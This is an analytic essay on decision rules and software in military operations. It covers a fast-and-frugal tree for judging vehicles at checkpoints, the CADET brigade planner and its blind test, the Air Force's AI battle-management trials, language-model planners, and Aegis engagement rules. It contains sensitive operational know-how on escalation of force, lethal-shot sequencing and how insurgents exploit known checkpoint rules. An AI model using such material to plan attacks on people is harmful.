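With the questions in this order, four trees are possible, because each of the first two questions can end the decision with either verdict. The trees differ in how they balance missed attackers against wrongly flagged civilians. If the tree judged every lone driver hostile, it would flag all 163 harmless lone drivers in the reports. Commanders must judge how many such mistakes are acceptable, and interviews with instructors cannot settle that question.

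The instructors were also much better at choosing clues than at estimating probabilities. Keller and colleagues asked five of them, all of whom had served only in Kosovo, what share of vehicles of each type would be attackers. The instructors estimated 50% for a lone driver at high speed, and 75% if there was another threat sign. These answers and their estimates of how common each type was imply that about one approaching vehicle in 50 carried a bomber. At that rate, a checkpoint that saw a hundred cars a day would have met two bombers daily, but the reports record seven attacks in six years. Like Dawes's equal-weight rule, the tree does not need precise estimates.

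### Why seven attacks were too few

Keller and Katsikopoulos explain why the usual alternative, fitting a statistical model to the reports, would not have worked. A model fitted to the 1,053 harmless incidents would classify every vehicle as harmless. It would be right about 99.3% of the 1,060 vehicles but would miss every bomber.

Adding the seven attack reports hardly helps, because they describe the damage and leave out what the soldiers saw beforehand. The only clue they contain is that each attack killed a single attacker, so a model fitted to all 1,060 reports would classify every lone driver as a bomber. A Bayesian model, which updates a prior estimate of the risk, would need a trustworthy prior, and the researchers searched for one without success.

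Seven cases are also weak support for the tree's first question. Even if 35% of all suicide bombers travelled with a passenger, there would be a 5% chance (0.65⁷) that none of the seven did. The main support is the experts' argument about why insurgents would send bombers alone, which could stop being true if the insurgents changed their methods.

### Testing the tree on past incidents

Keller and Katsikopoulos designed the tree before they obtained the reports, so they could use the reports to test it. The table shows the results for the 1,053 harmless vehicles.

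| Type of vehicle | Vehicles | Actual civilian casualties | Projected casualties with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one occupant | 890 | 183 | 0 |
| One occupant, not complying | 74 | 10 | 74 |
| One occupant, complying, no other threat sign | 85 | 8 | 0 |
| One occupant, complying, other threat sign | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 1,053 | 204 | 78 |

Projected casualties fall by 62%, and the whole reduction comes from vehicles the tree clears, mostly those with several occupants. The tree would have protected the two people in the Corolla, but projected casualties among innocent lone drivers who did not comply rise from 10 to 74.

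These projections assume that soldiers harm every driver the tree flags, harm nobody else and always obey the tree. The first assumption is pessimistic, since soldiers hurt 10 people in the 74 incidents with lone drivers who did not comply. The second is optimistic, because soldiers would probably still fire warning shots at cleared vehicles that kept coming. Keller and colleagues found that warning shots hurt somebody about 3% of the time, so one shot at each of the 975 cleared vehicles would add about 29 incidents with casualties.

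Soldiers are also unlikely to follow the tree every time, but it could reduce casualties even if they sometimes ignored it. Soldiers hurt 191 people in the vehicles the tree would have cleared. Even if they harmed all 78 flagged drivers, total casualties would be lower than before as long as they ignored the tree for fewer than about two-thirds of the cleared vehicles.

The timing of the second question could matter more. The counts of soldiers' responses imply that all 1,053 drivers failed to comply at some point, yet the table lists 89 lone drivers as complying, presumably because they stopped later. A soldier who asked about compliance straight after the first ignored signal might have flagged all 163 lone drivers. An army that adopted the tree would need to specify how long soldiers should wait before asking the second question.

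The reports also leave out many vehicles whose drivers stopped at the first shout, because soldiers wrote a report only if they had at least shown a weapon. Nobody knows how many of these drivers there were, but the tree would have flagged some of them, such as a man alone in a car that matched an intelligence report. The count of 78 flagged civilians is therefore probably too low.

### What to do with a flagged driver

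Suppose the tree had caught all seven bombers. The reports cannot show this, because they do not record whether the bombers complied. The tree would then have flagged 78 civilians and 7 attackers:

7 / (78 + 7) = 7 / 85 ≈ 8%.

About 92% of flagged drivers would still be innocent. The tree flags only 7% of harmless vehicles, but harmless vehicles outnumber attackers in the reports by 150 to 1, so it flags eleven times as many harmless vehicles as there are attackers. A flag raises the probability of an attack about twelvefold, from 0.7% to 8%. Including the unrecorded vehicles would lower this probability further.

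The tree sorts vehicles into two groups, but someone still has to decide what soldiers should do about each, so it would be a serious mistake to treat "hostile" as permission to kill. Keller and colleagues used the reports of harmless vehicles to estimate what happened after each action.

| Action | Killed or hurt somebody | Driver complied, nobody hurt | Vehicle drove on, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
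| Flare or dazzling laser | 1% | 39% | 60% |
| Warning shot | 3% | 89% | 8% |
| Disabling shot | 29% | 65% | 6% |
| Lethal shot | 72% | 28% | 0% |

They then simulated about 187,000 combinations of actions on 200,000 imaginary vehicles, using the instructors' estimates of how many were attackers. They assumed that bombers never comply and that soldiers have time for only two actions against a fast car. In the version they preferred, soldiers respond to a lone, fast driver with a disabling shot and then a lethal one. This result depended partly on their order of priorities, because they first kept the combinations that stopped the most attackers and only then compared the harm to civilians.

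It looks much worse with the numbers from the reports. If soldiers applied that sequence to the 85 flagged drivers, they would hurt about 26 civilians and stop an average of 5.6 of the 7 attackers. With a warning shot followed by a lethal shot, they would hurt about 7 civilians and stop 5.1 attackers. The harsher sequence therefore hurts about 38 more civilians for each extra attacker it stops. A commander should see these figures before choosing, but they do not settle the choice, because a bomber can kill many people.

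The warning shot also helps soldiers tell attackers from civilians. After it, about six civilians and nearly seven attackers would still be driving towards the soldiers, so the chance that a given driver was hostile would rise from 8% to about half. The estimate is rough, and it fails if bombers stop to get close. Keller and Katsikopoulos suggest that soldiers might begin with either a warning shot or a disabling shot when the tree flags a vehicle. The 8% figure favours the warning shot whenever there is time for one.

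### When simple rules match fitted models

It may seem odd that three questions from interviews could compete with statistical methods at all. The explanation lies in how prediction errors arise:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average answer over many possible training sets. Variance is how much the method's answers change from one training set to another. Noise is the part that no method can predict.

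Suppose 30% of bombers drive taxis. In a sample of seven attacks, about two should involve a taxi, but roughly one sample in five would contain either none or at least four. A model trained on such a sample could easily rate taxis as safe or as very dangerous. A written rule that ignores taxis has some bias because it leaves out a real clue, but it gives the same answer whichever seven attacks occurred. Training on thousands of attacks would shrink the model's variance, while the rule's bias would remain.

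Keller and Katsikopoulos review several comparisons across many subjects, from biology to transport. The simple rules in these comparisons use one fact at a time and stop at the first that is enough to make the decision.

| Task | Share of data used for fitting | Best simple rule | Best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options, 20 datasets | 50% | 76% correct | 76% correct |
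| Classification, 30 datasets | 85% | 78% | 82% |
| Classification, 30 datasets | 15% | 75% | 76% |
| Choosing between two options, 51 datasets | All but one case | 78% | 79% |

The differences are small on average but can be large in a particular dataset. In the group of 51, the accuracy of the best simple rule ranged from 40% to 92%. When trained on only 3–15% of the data, simple rules beat a standard probabilistic classifier on the 20 datasets, in one case by more than five percentage points. *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2018) found that fast-and-frugal trees also outperformed leading methods for predicting software defects. Keller and Katsikopoulos cite a military case in which a tree found all the unexploded munitions among 216 buried objects with 3% false alarms, performing as well as a more complex model.

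Simple rules lose little accuracy when one clue outweighs all the others together. If three clues should have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the last two can never overturn the first, so a rule can safely stop after the first. Simple rules do worse when the clues overlap or depend on one another. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) points out that such rules ignore the relationships between clues and do not become more complex when the data would support it. A rule that counts threat signs might treat "driving fast" and "not slowing down" as two separate warnings when they are largely the same fact.

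For most of the rules in these comparisons, the order of the clues also came from data. The results therefore show that a simple structure can work well, but not that officers will choose the right clues.

The case for simple rules on small datasets has also weakened recently. Developers now train neural networks on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables, so the networks learn general patterns before they see a user's data. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers' report on one such model, states that models of this kind have overtaken the previous best methods on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested several on loan defaults. Each model's score was the probability that it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. With 750 past loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 and logistic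 regression, a standard statistical model, scored 0.673. When only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted, the scores were 0.718 and 0.689.

Health data show a similar pattern. In *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026), a study of childhood anaemia in 16 countries, an earlier version of TabPFN did best with fewer than about 200 local training cases, but the ranking of the models was least stable in that range.

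An army with a few hundred well-recorded cases should therefore test a pretrained model against its written rule. Such a model would still fail on the checkpoint reports, because pretraining cannot restore clues that nobody wrote down. Very rare events also remain difficult. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) describes pretrained models whose performance dropped sharply once negative cases outnumbered positive ones by 200 to 1, even though 10,000 training cases at that ratio include about 50 positives. Baesens and colleagues found that TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 of their datasets. A model can rank drivers well and still give a misleading probability, which matters if soldiers use the probability to decide when to shoot.

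### An enemy who learns the rule

Insurgents who watch a checkpoint can work out its rule. Under the tree, a bomber who brings a passenger passes at the first question. Even if the car ignored every signal and matched an intelligence report exactly, the soldiers would never reach the questions about signals and intelligence.

Insurgents used this trick in Baghdad in 2007. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bombers are said to use young decoys*, soldiers stopped a car at a checkpoint but let it through because children were in the back seat. The adults parked near a market, ran and detonated the car with the children inside, killing them and three bystanders. CBS News' *Iraqi Police* reported that the driver got permission to park by saying he was leaving his children there. The experts' reasoning about the loss of a second bomber does not apply to a group willing to use children as decoys.

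The tree could be revised to ask about specific intelligence before counting occupants, but it would then have flagged the Corolla too, because the soldiers who shot at that car had matching intelligence. Keller and Katsikopoulos say that the tree could be adapted to new data if attackers began to travel in pairs. With about one recorded attack every ten months, however, the new data would arrive slowly, and people would die in the attacks that supplied it. Any army that used the tree would need someone to keep watching for changes in the enemy's methods.

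It would also have to decide how much to tell the public. A soldier suggested to McChrystal that units explain to local communities which behaviour looked threatening, and the general agreed. Telling drivers to slow down when soldiers signal would help innocent drivers and reveal little that attackers could use, but announcing that soldiers wave through cars with passengers would encourage bombers to carry passengers.

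### Can officers learn such rules?

Keller and Katsikopoulos never tested their tree with soldiers in the field. The best evidence on whether military people can use such a tree comes from Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson's *Training Fast and Frugal Heuristics in Military Decision Making* (2020). They studied a different decision, in which a British platoon commander has to secure a road junction so that a convoy can pass.

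To find the clues without relying on experts to explain themselves, the researchers wrote 32 versions of the scenario, varying 14 facts such as visibility and enemy strength. Six instructors from the Infantry Battle School rated how correct it would be in each version to attack, defend, withdraw or call for outside fire. The researchers then used regression to work out which facts had influenced the ratings. This method could suit experts like Klein's fire lieutenant, who made a good decision but could not say why.

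A rule using only three facts reproduced about 80% of the instructors' decisions. The facts were how good the platoon's approach route was, how strong the enemy was and whether civilians were present. The 80% figure probably overstates the rule's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers tested the rule on the same scenarios they had used to build it.

They then ran a randomised trial with 58 officer cadets and junior officers, none of whom had operational experience. Everyone judged three scenarios. One group then had about two hours of training in the rule and judged three more scenarios, applying the rule from memory. The control group judged the second set using the methods the Army had taught them. The trial measured accuracy as closeness to the instructors' average ratings on the six-point scale. The trained group's average error fell from 1.09 to 0.98 points and the control group's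 from 1.13 to 1.06, with no statistically significant difference between the groups (*p* = 0.30).

The trained group reported lower mental demand, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). Effort, time pressure and overall workload did not differ significantly, so the participants found the rule frugal but not fast. Since the researchers tested five workload measures, one result this close to the 0.05 threshold could easily be due to chance. The control group also did both sets of scenarios back to back, which may have tired them.

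Banks and colleagues conclude that the rule was as effective as the standard method, but the trial supports only the weaker claim that two hours of training did no detectable harm to the decisions of people who already knew another method. With 58 participants, the trial could have missed a modest difference in either direction. Because it measured accuracy against the instructors' ratings, an officer who found a better plan than theirs would have scored as less accurate.

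The rule also covers only the first choice. If the result is "attack", the lieutenant still has to decide which flank to attack from and what each section of the platoon should do.

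## Turning a commander's concept into a detailed plan

A lieutenant can work out the details of a platoon attack alone, but a brigade's staff needs several hours to do the same work for a brigade. The commander's concept may be a sketch map and a few sentences, which the staff has to turn into tasks, times, routes and supplies for every unit. Written rules suit most of this work better than they suit choosing the concept. By the early 2000s the US Army had paid for a computer program that did much of it.

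The program was CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool. A small company began developing it in 1996, according to *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016). *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account of how it worked and reports the experiments that compared it with Army staffs.

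### From a sketch to hundreds of tasks

Suppose the enemy has crossed the river and taken a village. The brigade commander's concept for retaking it is to have a fresh battalion pass through the battalion holding the line and seize the village. An officer draws this on a screen map and fills in the details. CADET typically receives 5–50 units, 50–500 map features such as boundaries and passable corridors, and 2–20 high-level activities, including what the staff expects the enemy to do. The officer can also specify timing, for example that one attack must begin before another.

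The program then expands each activity into smaller ones, using a written procedure in its knowledge base for every kind of activity it can plan. The procedure for laying a minefield, for instance, adds a move if the unit is too far from the site and a resupply if it has too few mines. The procedure for an advance follows the route and adds an activity for each enemy unit, obstacle or shortage that the battalion is likely to meet. These activities depend on the purpose of the advance, because a battalion making a feint should respond to an enemy unit differently from one that has to take a village.

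CADET expands a plan in increments of 10–20 activities, about 5% of the finished plan, starting with the most important and most tightly constrained. It schedules these activities, finds routes for them and estimates losses and supplies before it expands anything else. The designers mixed these steps because each affects the others. If the fresh battalion takes a longer road to stay hidden, it burns more fuel and arrives later, perhaps after enemy reinforcements, which would change the battle it has to fight. Kott and colleagues found that much larger and much smaller increments both produced worse plans.

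To schedule an activity, the program starts with a range of possible start times and narrows it. Suppose the battalion can start seizing the village between 04:00 and 06:00, and a second unit can start securing it between 05:00 and 06:00. A rule requires the seizure to start between 30 minutes and two hours before the securing. The seizure must therefore start within the overlap of two ranges:

[04:00, 06:00] ∩ [05:00 − 2:00, 06:00 − 0:30] = [04:00, 05:30].

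If the ranges did not overlap, the plan would not be feasible without changes. Within the remaining ranges, CADET assigns units and times by simple priorities based on how constrained an activity is, how early it comes and how much it matters militarily. It finds routes with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network, where "shortest" can mean fastest or best concealed.

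The developers first estimated losses with formulas that Trevor Dupuy published in 1990. The results did not match what users expected, so the developers consulted panels of officers and changed the equations to fit the officers' judgement. The new estimates were easier for users to accept, but agreement with officers is not evidence of accuracy. If officers generally underestimate losses in attacks on villages, a program calibrated this way will too.

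### Adding the enemy

CADET expands the enemy's expected plan alongside the brigade's, and its rules add reactions that the officer did not enter. For example, when a fresh battalion passes through another battalion's line, both are vulnerable to artillery. The procedure for this manoeuvre therefore checks for enemy guns within range and, if it finds any, adds an enemy activity in which they shell the battalion passing through. That activity has its own procedure, which assigns suitable units to locate the guns and fire back, so the brigade's response is planned before any shelling starts.

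The chain stops after three moves (action, reaction and counteraction), the same sequence Army staffs use when they war-game a plan by hand. Kott and colleagues tried longer chains and found that they added detail without making the plan more useful, because each move depends on a guess that the previous one will happen. If each guess had a 60% chance of being right, the reaction would have a 60% chance of happening, the counteraction 36% and a fourth move 22%.

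CADET predicts the enemy's reaction by applying a rule to the situation, rather than comparing many possible replies as a chess program does. Sometimes the predicted reaction would expose the enemy to a devastating reply, so a competent enemy would do something else. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that a large part of the plan would then be wrong. They think the risk is small because the experts who wrote the rules already had likely replies in mind. That defence is reasonable for an enemy whose habits the experts know, but weaker for a new enemy or one with new weapons.

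### What the program leaves to officers

A run took about 20 seconds on a laptop of the time and produced up to 500 activities. CADET displayed them on a map and in a synchronisation matrix, a chart with time across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and supply down the side. The officer could then change the concept and run the program again, or edit the details directly. Reaching a satisfactory plan usually took 5 to 30 minutes.

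Many planning programs backtrack when they hit a conflict, undoing earlier choices until everything fits, but CADET almost never does. For example, if the only artillery battery in range already has another task, the program marks the activity as questionable, finishes the plan and shows the problem to the officer. The designers had found that officers could often resolve such conflicts using knowledge that was not in the rules. A commander might also accept the risk, or realise that the concept needed changing. Kott and colleagues add that good plans in war are often barely feasible, because both sides are trying as hard as they can. A program that searched until it satisfied every constraint might discard a bold plan before the commander saw it.

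It is sensible for the program to predict that the battalion will arrive forty minutes late and for the commander to judge whether that matters. The commander also supplies the concept, because CADET has little ability to devise a strategy.

The aid takes over some calculations that staffs often get wrong. Ground and colleagues list three common errors in plans made by hand: leaving units idle, assigning support from units that are out of range, and giving one unit too much to do. Officers who wanted a drone to watch a target continuously also tended to forget the time it needed for refuelling and maintenance. Suppose a drone can watch for two hours but needs another two to fly home, refuel and return. Continuous coverage then takes two drones, and an officer who forgets the time away from the target might assign only one, leaving two-hour gaps.

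### Why the designers chose simple methods

CADET's designers decided against several more powerful methods. Classical planning programs search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, but they would have needed an enormous model of the battlefield and handled scheduling poorly. Game-theory methods choose a strategy by weighing both sides' options, whereas CADET had to follow the strategy the commander had already chosen. Another planner automatically worked out how to counter the enemy, but the designers doubted that officers would trust a process they could not follow. The designers had also intended to use a more elaborate search for scheduling, but found that simple priorities ran faster and gave results that users understood better.

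Rule-based aids were fast and clear, but they could not guarantee that a plan was the best available. That tradeoff was probably a good one for this job, because much of the input is guesswork about the enemy, and an optimal plan based on a wrong guess has little value.

Officers using CADET could step through an expansion about ten tasks at a time and intervene at any point, but most did so only a few times. Once they trusted the program, they let it run to the end. They also had trouble reading its synchronisation matrix, although the format was familiar. Kott and colleagues suggest that such charts work as shorthand for people's own reasoning but convey other people's poorly, and CADET's charts were unusually large. The rules are open to inspection, but this is a safeguard only if someone inspects them, and an officer may not do so when faced with several hundred entries.

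The expansion procedures also took more work to write and maintain than any other part of the knowledge base. Officers without programming skills could use a point-and-click editor to add possibly most, but not all, of the activity types they needed.

### The blind test

Kott and colleagues took five brigade attack scenarios from Army exercises and collected the concepts and handwritten matrices the staffs had produced. They then ran CADET on the same concepts. A retired officer reviewed its output and changed or deleted no more than 2–3% of the entries.

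The researchers then disguised how each matrix was made. They added or removed spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to create one version that looked handmade and one that looked computer-made, which gave 20 packages in total. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded four packages each without knowing how they were made, and no judge saw the same scenario twice. They graded correctness and completeness from 1 to 10, where 5 was the typical quality of Army plans.

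CADET's plans received a mean grade of 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Ground and colleagues report that CADET did better than the staffs in two scenarios, worse in two and equally well in one. Kott and colleagues conclude that the program worked much faster "without loss of quality".

The test was too small to establish that. Nine judges with four packages each make 36 gradings, or about 18 for each side. The standard error of the difference is therefore

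2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67,

and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 points worse for CADET to 1.1 points better. This is approximate, since grades from the same judge are not fully independent. A real difference of a point would have been important, because the average grades for the four kinds of package all lay between 3.9 and 5.0. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would have needed about 63 gradings a side.

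Neatness may also have affected the grades. In their original styles, CADET's plans averaged 4.4 and the staffs' 3.9. If the groups were of similar size, the overall averages imply that the staffs' plans scored about 4.9 after the researchers tidied them, and CADET's about 4.0 after the researchers added mistakes. A fair comparison is between plans that look alike, and among the tidy plans, the staffs' scored higher. These differences could be due to chance.

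The claim about speed is stronger but needs adjusting. CADET's plans took about 0.4 person-hours each, nearly all of it the retired officer's review, while the staffs' plans took about 16, a fortyfold saving in labour. The staffs' figure is an estimate from people who knew similar exercises, because nobody had recorded the actual hours. It assumes four or five officers working for three or four hours, so the saving in elapsed time was only about tenfold. The researchers also did not count the time needed to enter the concept, because they expected future headquarters to receive it in digital form. If entering it took one officer an hour, the saving in labour would fall to about elevenfold, which would still be very useful to a brigade.

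In a matrix with 500 entries, edits to 2–3% of them would amount to 10–15 corrections by an experienced officer. The judges therefore graded the combined work of the program and the officer, and their grades do not show how good the plans would have been without the corrections. No one tested the plans in combat or in a simulation, so the grades reflect only what senior officers thought of them on paper.

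### Would the plans become predictable?

Some planners the developers interviewed worried that a computer would produce simplistic plans that an enemy could predict. Others said tactical planning was an art and dismissed any attempt to automate it.

The Army looked into these worries in an experiment at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, summarised by Kott and colleagues. Two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels, with 11 to 23 years of service, went through a full cycle of brigade planning. One team worked by hand, and the other used CADET with several other aids. Their plans were comparable in quality, but the team with the aids finished much faster. The observers saw no sign that the aids encouraged planning by the book. They thought that officers who could test ideas quickly might even try more unusual ones.

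Kott and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the experiment "dispelled the concerns". There was only one team on each side, so any difference or similarity might have come from the officers rather than the software. Nor can anyone tell from one set of plans whether an enemy who had seen twenty such plans could predict the next. A better test would be to give an opposing staff a series of earlier plans and ask it to forecast a new one, then repeat this with plans made by hand.

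An enemy could probably predict the details of a CADET plan more easily than its overall concept, because the commander still chooses where to attack, and two commanders may choose very differently. CADET's rules produce the same details whenever the situation is the same, so an enemy who learned that the brigade always assigns certain guns to counter-battery fire during a passage of lines could plan around that. Staffs trained in the same published doctrine have a similar weakness, though they apply the doctrine less consistently.

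### The Air Force trials of 2025 and 2026

Much more recent evidence comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week trial in Las Vegas, software teams from several companies and one from the Air Force build tools for a small part of battle management and test them with the officers and enlisted personnel who do that work. A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH, linked three of these parts.

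| Trial | Job | People without the tools | Tools | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choosing weapons for a target | About 16 minutes for 3 options | About 8 seconds for 10 options | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | Generating courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% of people's options valid, 97% of the best tool's |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identifying possible actions, choosing weapons, generating courses of action | 50–60 minutes for one task | Five or six tasks in the same time | Not reported |

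The times and numbers of options for DASH 2 come from a Space Force general quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Other official figures differ. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, says the tools were sixteen times faster, but taking 8 seconds instead of 16 minutes would make them 120 times faster. The tools were clearly quick, but the exact ratio depends on what the Air Force counted.

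Having many options can be a burden as well as a benefit. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single correction would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, about 1,800 of 6,000 options would be invalid. No crew could check them all, so which ones they looked at would in effect depend on the ranking.

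Some of the errors were simple. For example, the general described a tool that recommended an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. A rule could easily have rejected that option if somebody had thought to write it and the program had weather data.

In DASH 3 the best tool scored 97% and people scored 48%, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's account. Ohlund cautioned in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and solve problems under pressure for an hour.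 The tools got the same material, but the company with the best one had reorganised all the data and adjusted the spreadsheets so that its software could read them.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people in general. Neither account includes the other tools' results or the number of options the Air Force graded. DASH 3 left the weakness exposed by the infrared example largely untested, because staff announced weather problems by hand instead of building them into the simulation. A fairer test would give specialists the same cleaned-up data and compare them with every tool. The result does show that software can outperform people who are overloaded with new information, as is common in war, but it is much weaker evidence of how a trained staff would do in its own field.

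Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps that the Air Force lists for producing an executable plan. Errors can accumulate when each tool relies on the previous tool's answer. If each of the three tools in a chain like MASH's gave a valid answer 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three answers would be valid only 73% of the time, unless people caught mistakes along the way.

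No such figure is available for MASH itself. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes one captain whose team had needed up to an hour to complete a single task. A week later, using the tool, the team completed five or six in that time. Part of that gain may have come from the week's practice. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported on the trial.

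Another DASH followed in July 2026. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes changes to the rules of engagement during the scenario and problems with no perfect answer, but gives no results for speed or validity. Such problems are closer to a commander's real work but harder to score.

### What was inside the tools

The trials are not good evidence about rules and neural networks because the public accounts do not name the method behind any tool's results, and the Air Force has kept the companies anonymous. Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the Air Force explained the requirements and expected outputs, but that the design in between was "totally up to industry".

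The best tool in DASH 3 might have been a language model, a rule-based program, a search algorithm or a mixture, so its 97% result is not evidence for or against any of them. Some details hint at a language model. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the tools in the first DASH, in April 2025, as "agentic AI", a term that usually refers to language models that carry out several steps by themselves. Henley's account of DASH 3 discusses language models' tendency to invent things, and Ohlund said his team saw no cases of it. But a program that generates hundreds of options per problem and improves greatly after one correction could also be an ordinary search through combinations of weapons and aircraft.

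### Planning with language models

Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory described COA-GPT in 2024. They put doctrine and a description of the mission into a language model's prompt, whereas CADET's developers had written a procedure for each activity. The commander supplies information as text or images, receives courses of action within seconds, and asks for changes in ordinary language. COA-GPT therefore proposes the concept itself, which CADET left to people.

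Goecks and Waytowich tested it in a military version of the computer game *StarCraft II*, where it produced sound plans faster than programs that learn by trial and error. Unlike in the CADET test, the plans were tried against an opponent. But Goecks and Waytowich compared it with other software, not with a staff, and a game leaves out much of what makes a brigade's plan difficult, such as supply and missing reports. Language models have also improved greatly since 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what such a planner could do now.

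The brigade at Fort Polk is better evidence about real staff work. Its language model drafted an order without anyone entering map features one by one or writing expansion rules, but the section chiefs had to correct mistakes such as wrong unit names and travel times. CADET took its units from a list and calculated travel times from a network of routes.

### Ammunition and air strikes

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) propose a more selective use of language models in *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study published in July. They work through two planning jobs that software could speed up. Neither proposed system exists yet, although some of the parts do.

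To supply artillery units with ammunition, planners have to forecast what the guns will fire, find out what each unit has left, order more and arrange delivery. Units report their stocks on forms that are reputedly incomplete and inaccurate, and planners coordinate by phone, email and chat. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose to feed data on stocks, planned targets, trucks and road conditions into one system. It would keep a draft order up to date for a commander to approve and plan deliveries much as parcel companies do.

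Planning air strikes normally takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first flight. Planners match each target with a weapon, each weapon with an aircraft, and each aircraft with a crew, escorts and tankers for refuelling. If the commander adds a target the day before, some aircraft have to leave other missions, and their tankers and escorts have to move as well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think scheduling software could work through late changes like this in minutes. They estimate that allocating aircraft might take a few hours, including human review, instead of the present 12 to 18 hours.

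The study proposes that experienced people choose the weapons and plan the tactics of each mission, while software collects the information. Language models would get narrow jobs, such as writing instructions for aircrew or preparing versions of documents that allies are allowed to see. The study rejects using one large language model that "does it all". This is sound advice for scheduling, because an algorithm, unlike a language model, can guarantee that no tanker is scheduled to be in two places at once.

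The comparison between air strikes and parcel delivery is limited because aircraft can come under fire and targets can move to avoid being hit. According to the study, the Army still has to solve routing across country and under threat, and data is a bigger obstacle than software. In its example, a target needs four missiles of a particular type, and a squadron has two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two, and two available pilots. The schedule looks feasible, but it fails if the pilots are not qualified to use that missile, and their qualifications may be recorded only in the squadron's own files.

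All the evidence on planning software understates the work of preparing the inputs. The CADET test did not time the entry of the concept, and the winning company in DASH 3 had prepared its data carefully. Even if the software produces a plan in 20 seconds, officers at a headquarters may spend an afternoon collecting the facts it needs.

### What survives of the older design

The tools in DASH 3 also took less than a minute, so speed no longer sets CADET apart. Its modest hardware requirements could still be useful, because a headquarters that has lost its network connection can run such a program on a laptop. Smaller language models can also run on portable computers, though they are less capable than the largest ones.

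Language models can clearly plan for a wider range of activities than the older rule-based design. CADET could plan only activities for which somebody had written a procedure, and those procedures were its most expensive part. When a brigade receives a new kind of drone, a language model can read the manual and draft a plan that uses it the same day. A rule-based planner cannot include the drone until somebody describes how it flies, refuels and fits in with everything else.

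CADET's main remaining advantage is that it handles time, distance and resources explicitly. An officer can delay the attack by an hour, run the program again and see which tasks no longer fit. A language model asked for the same change may also alter parts of the plan that the officer wanted to keep. When a wrong rule causes CADET to make a mistake, somebody can find the rule and correct it for every later plan. Lists of real units and a route calculator would have caught many of the errors at Fort Polk, which is a good reason to run such checks on any plan, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

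CADET shows conflicts without resolving them, and designers of newer planners could copy this practice because it does not depend on written rules. It may matter even more with a language model, whose draft can read smoothly even when two units need the same bridge at the same time. The plan should show the officer that conflict, with the times and units involved, so the officer can decide which unit waits.

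## Setting air-defence rules before the engagement

An air-defence crew may have less than a minute between a missile's first appearance on the screen and the last moment when firing would help, whereas an officer who sees in a plan that two units need the same bridge has time to decide which one waits. The air-defence commander therefore has to choose beforehand which objects count as threats, where and for how long that rule applies, and whether the machine may fire without approval. In making these choices, the commander decides how much danger to friendly aircraft is acceptable.

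Air-defence units also use standing orders of this kind that need no computer. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. If a friendly jet returns with broken identification equipment, the crew may shoot it down under "weapons free", but the jet is probably safe under the other two orders. By choosing the order before the engagement, the commander has largely decided what will happen to the jet.

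### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Aegis, which connects a warship's radar to its missiles, uses rules called doctrine statements that give the commander much finer control than the three standing orders. Each statement sets conditions for a track, the system's running record of one moving object. The conditions can include the object's speed, height, direction, distance and reply to an identification signal. When a track meets them, the system labels the track, alerts an operator or launches a missile, depending on the statement. Crews can switch statements on and off, and a separate switch blocks all launches whatever the statements specify.

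Take an invented case. A cruiser is sailing through a strait, airliners cross to the north at 10,000 metres, and the captain expects missiles from the eastern shore that skim the waves. The crew enters this statement:

*If a track comes from the east, flies below 100 metres at more than 250 metres per second, is closing on the ship and gives no friendly reply, then engage.*

The captain orders the crew to keep the rule active from 02:00 to 05:00, while the strike group's own jets are away. An airliner cannot meet the rule's conditions, however tired or confused the operators are, but a friendly jet that returns early, flying low with a failed transponder, could meet all of them.

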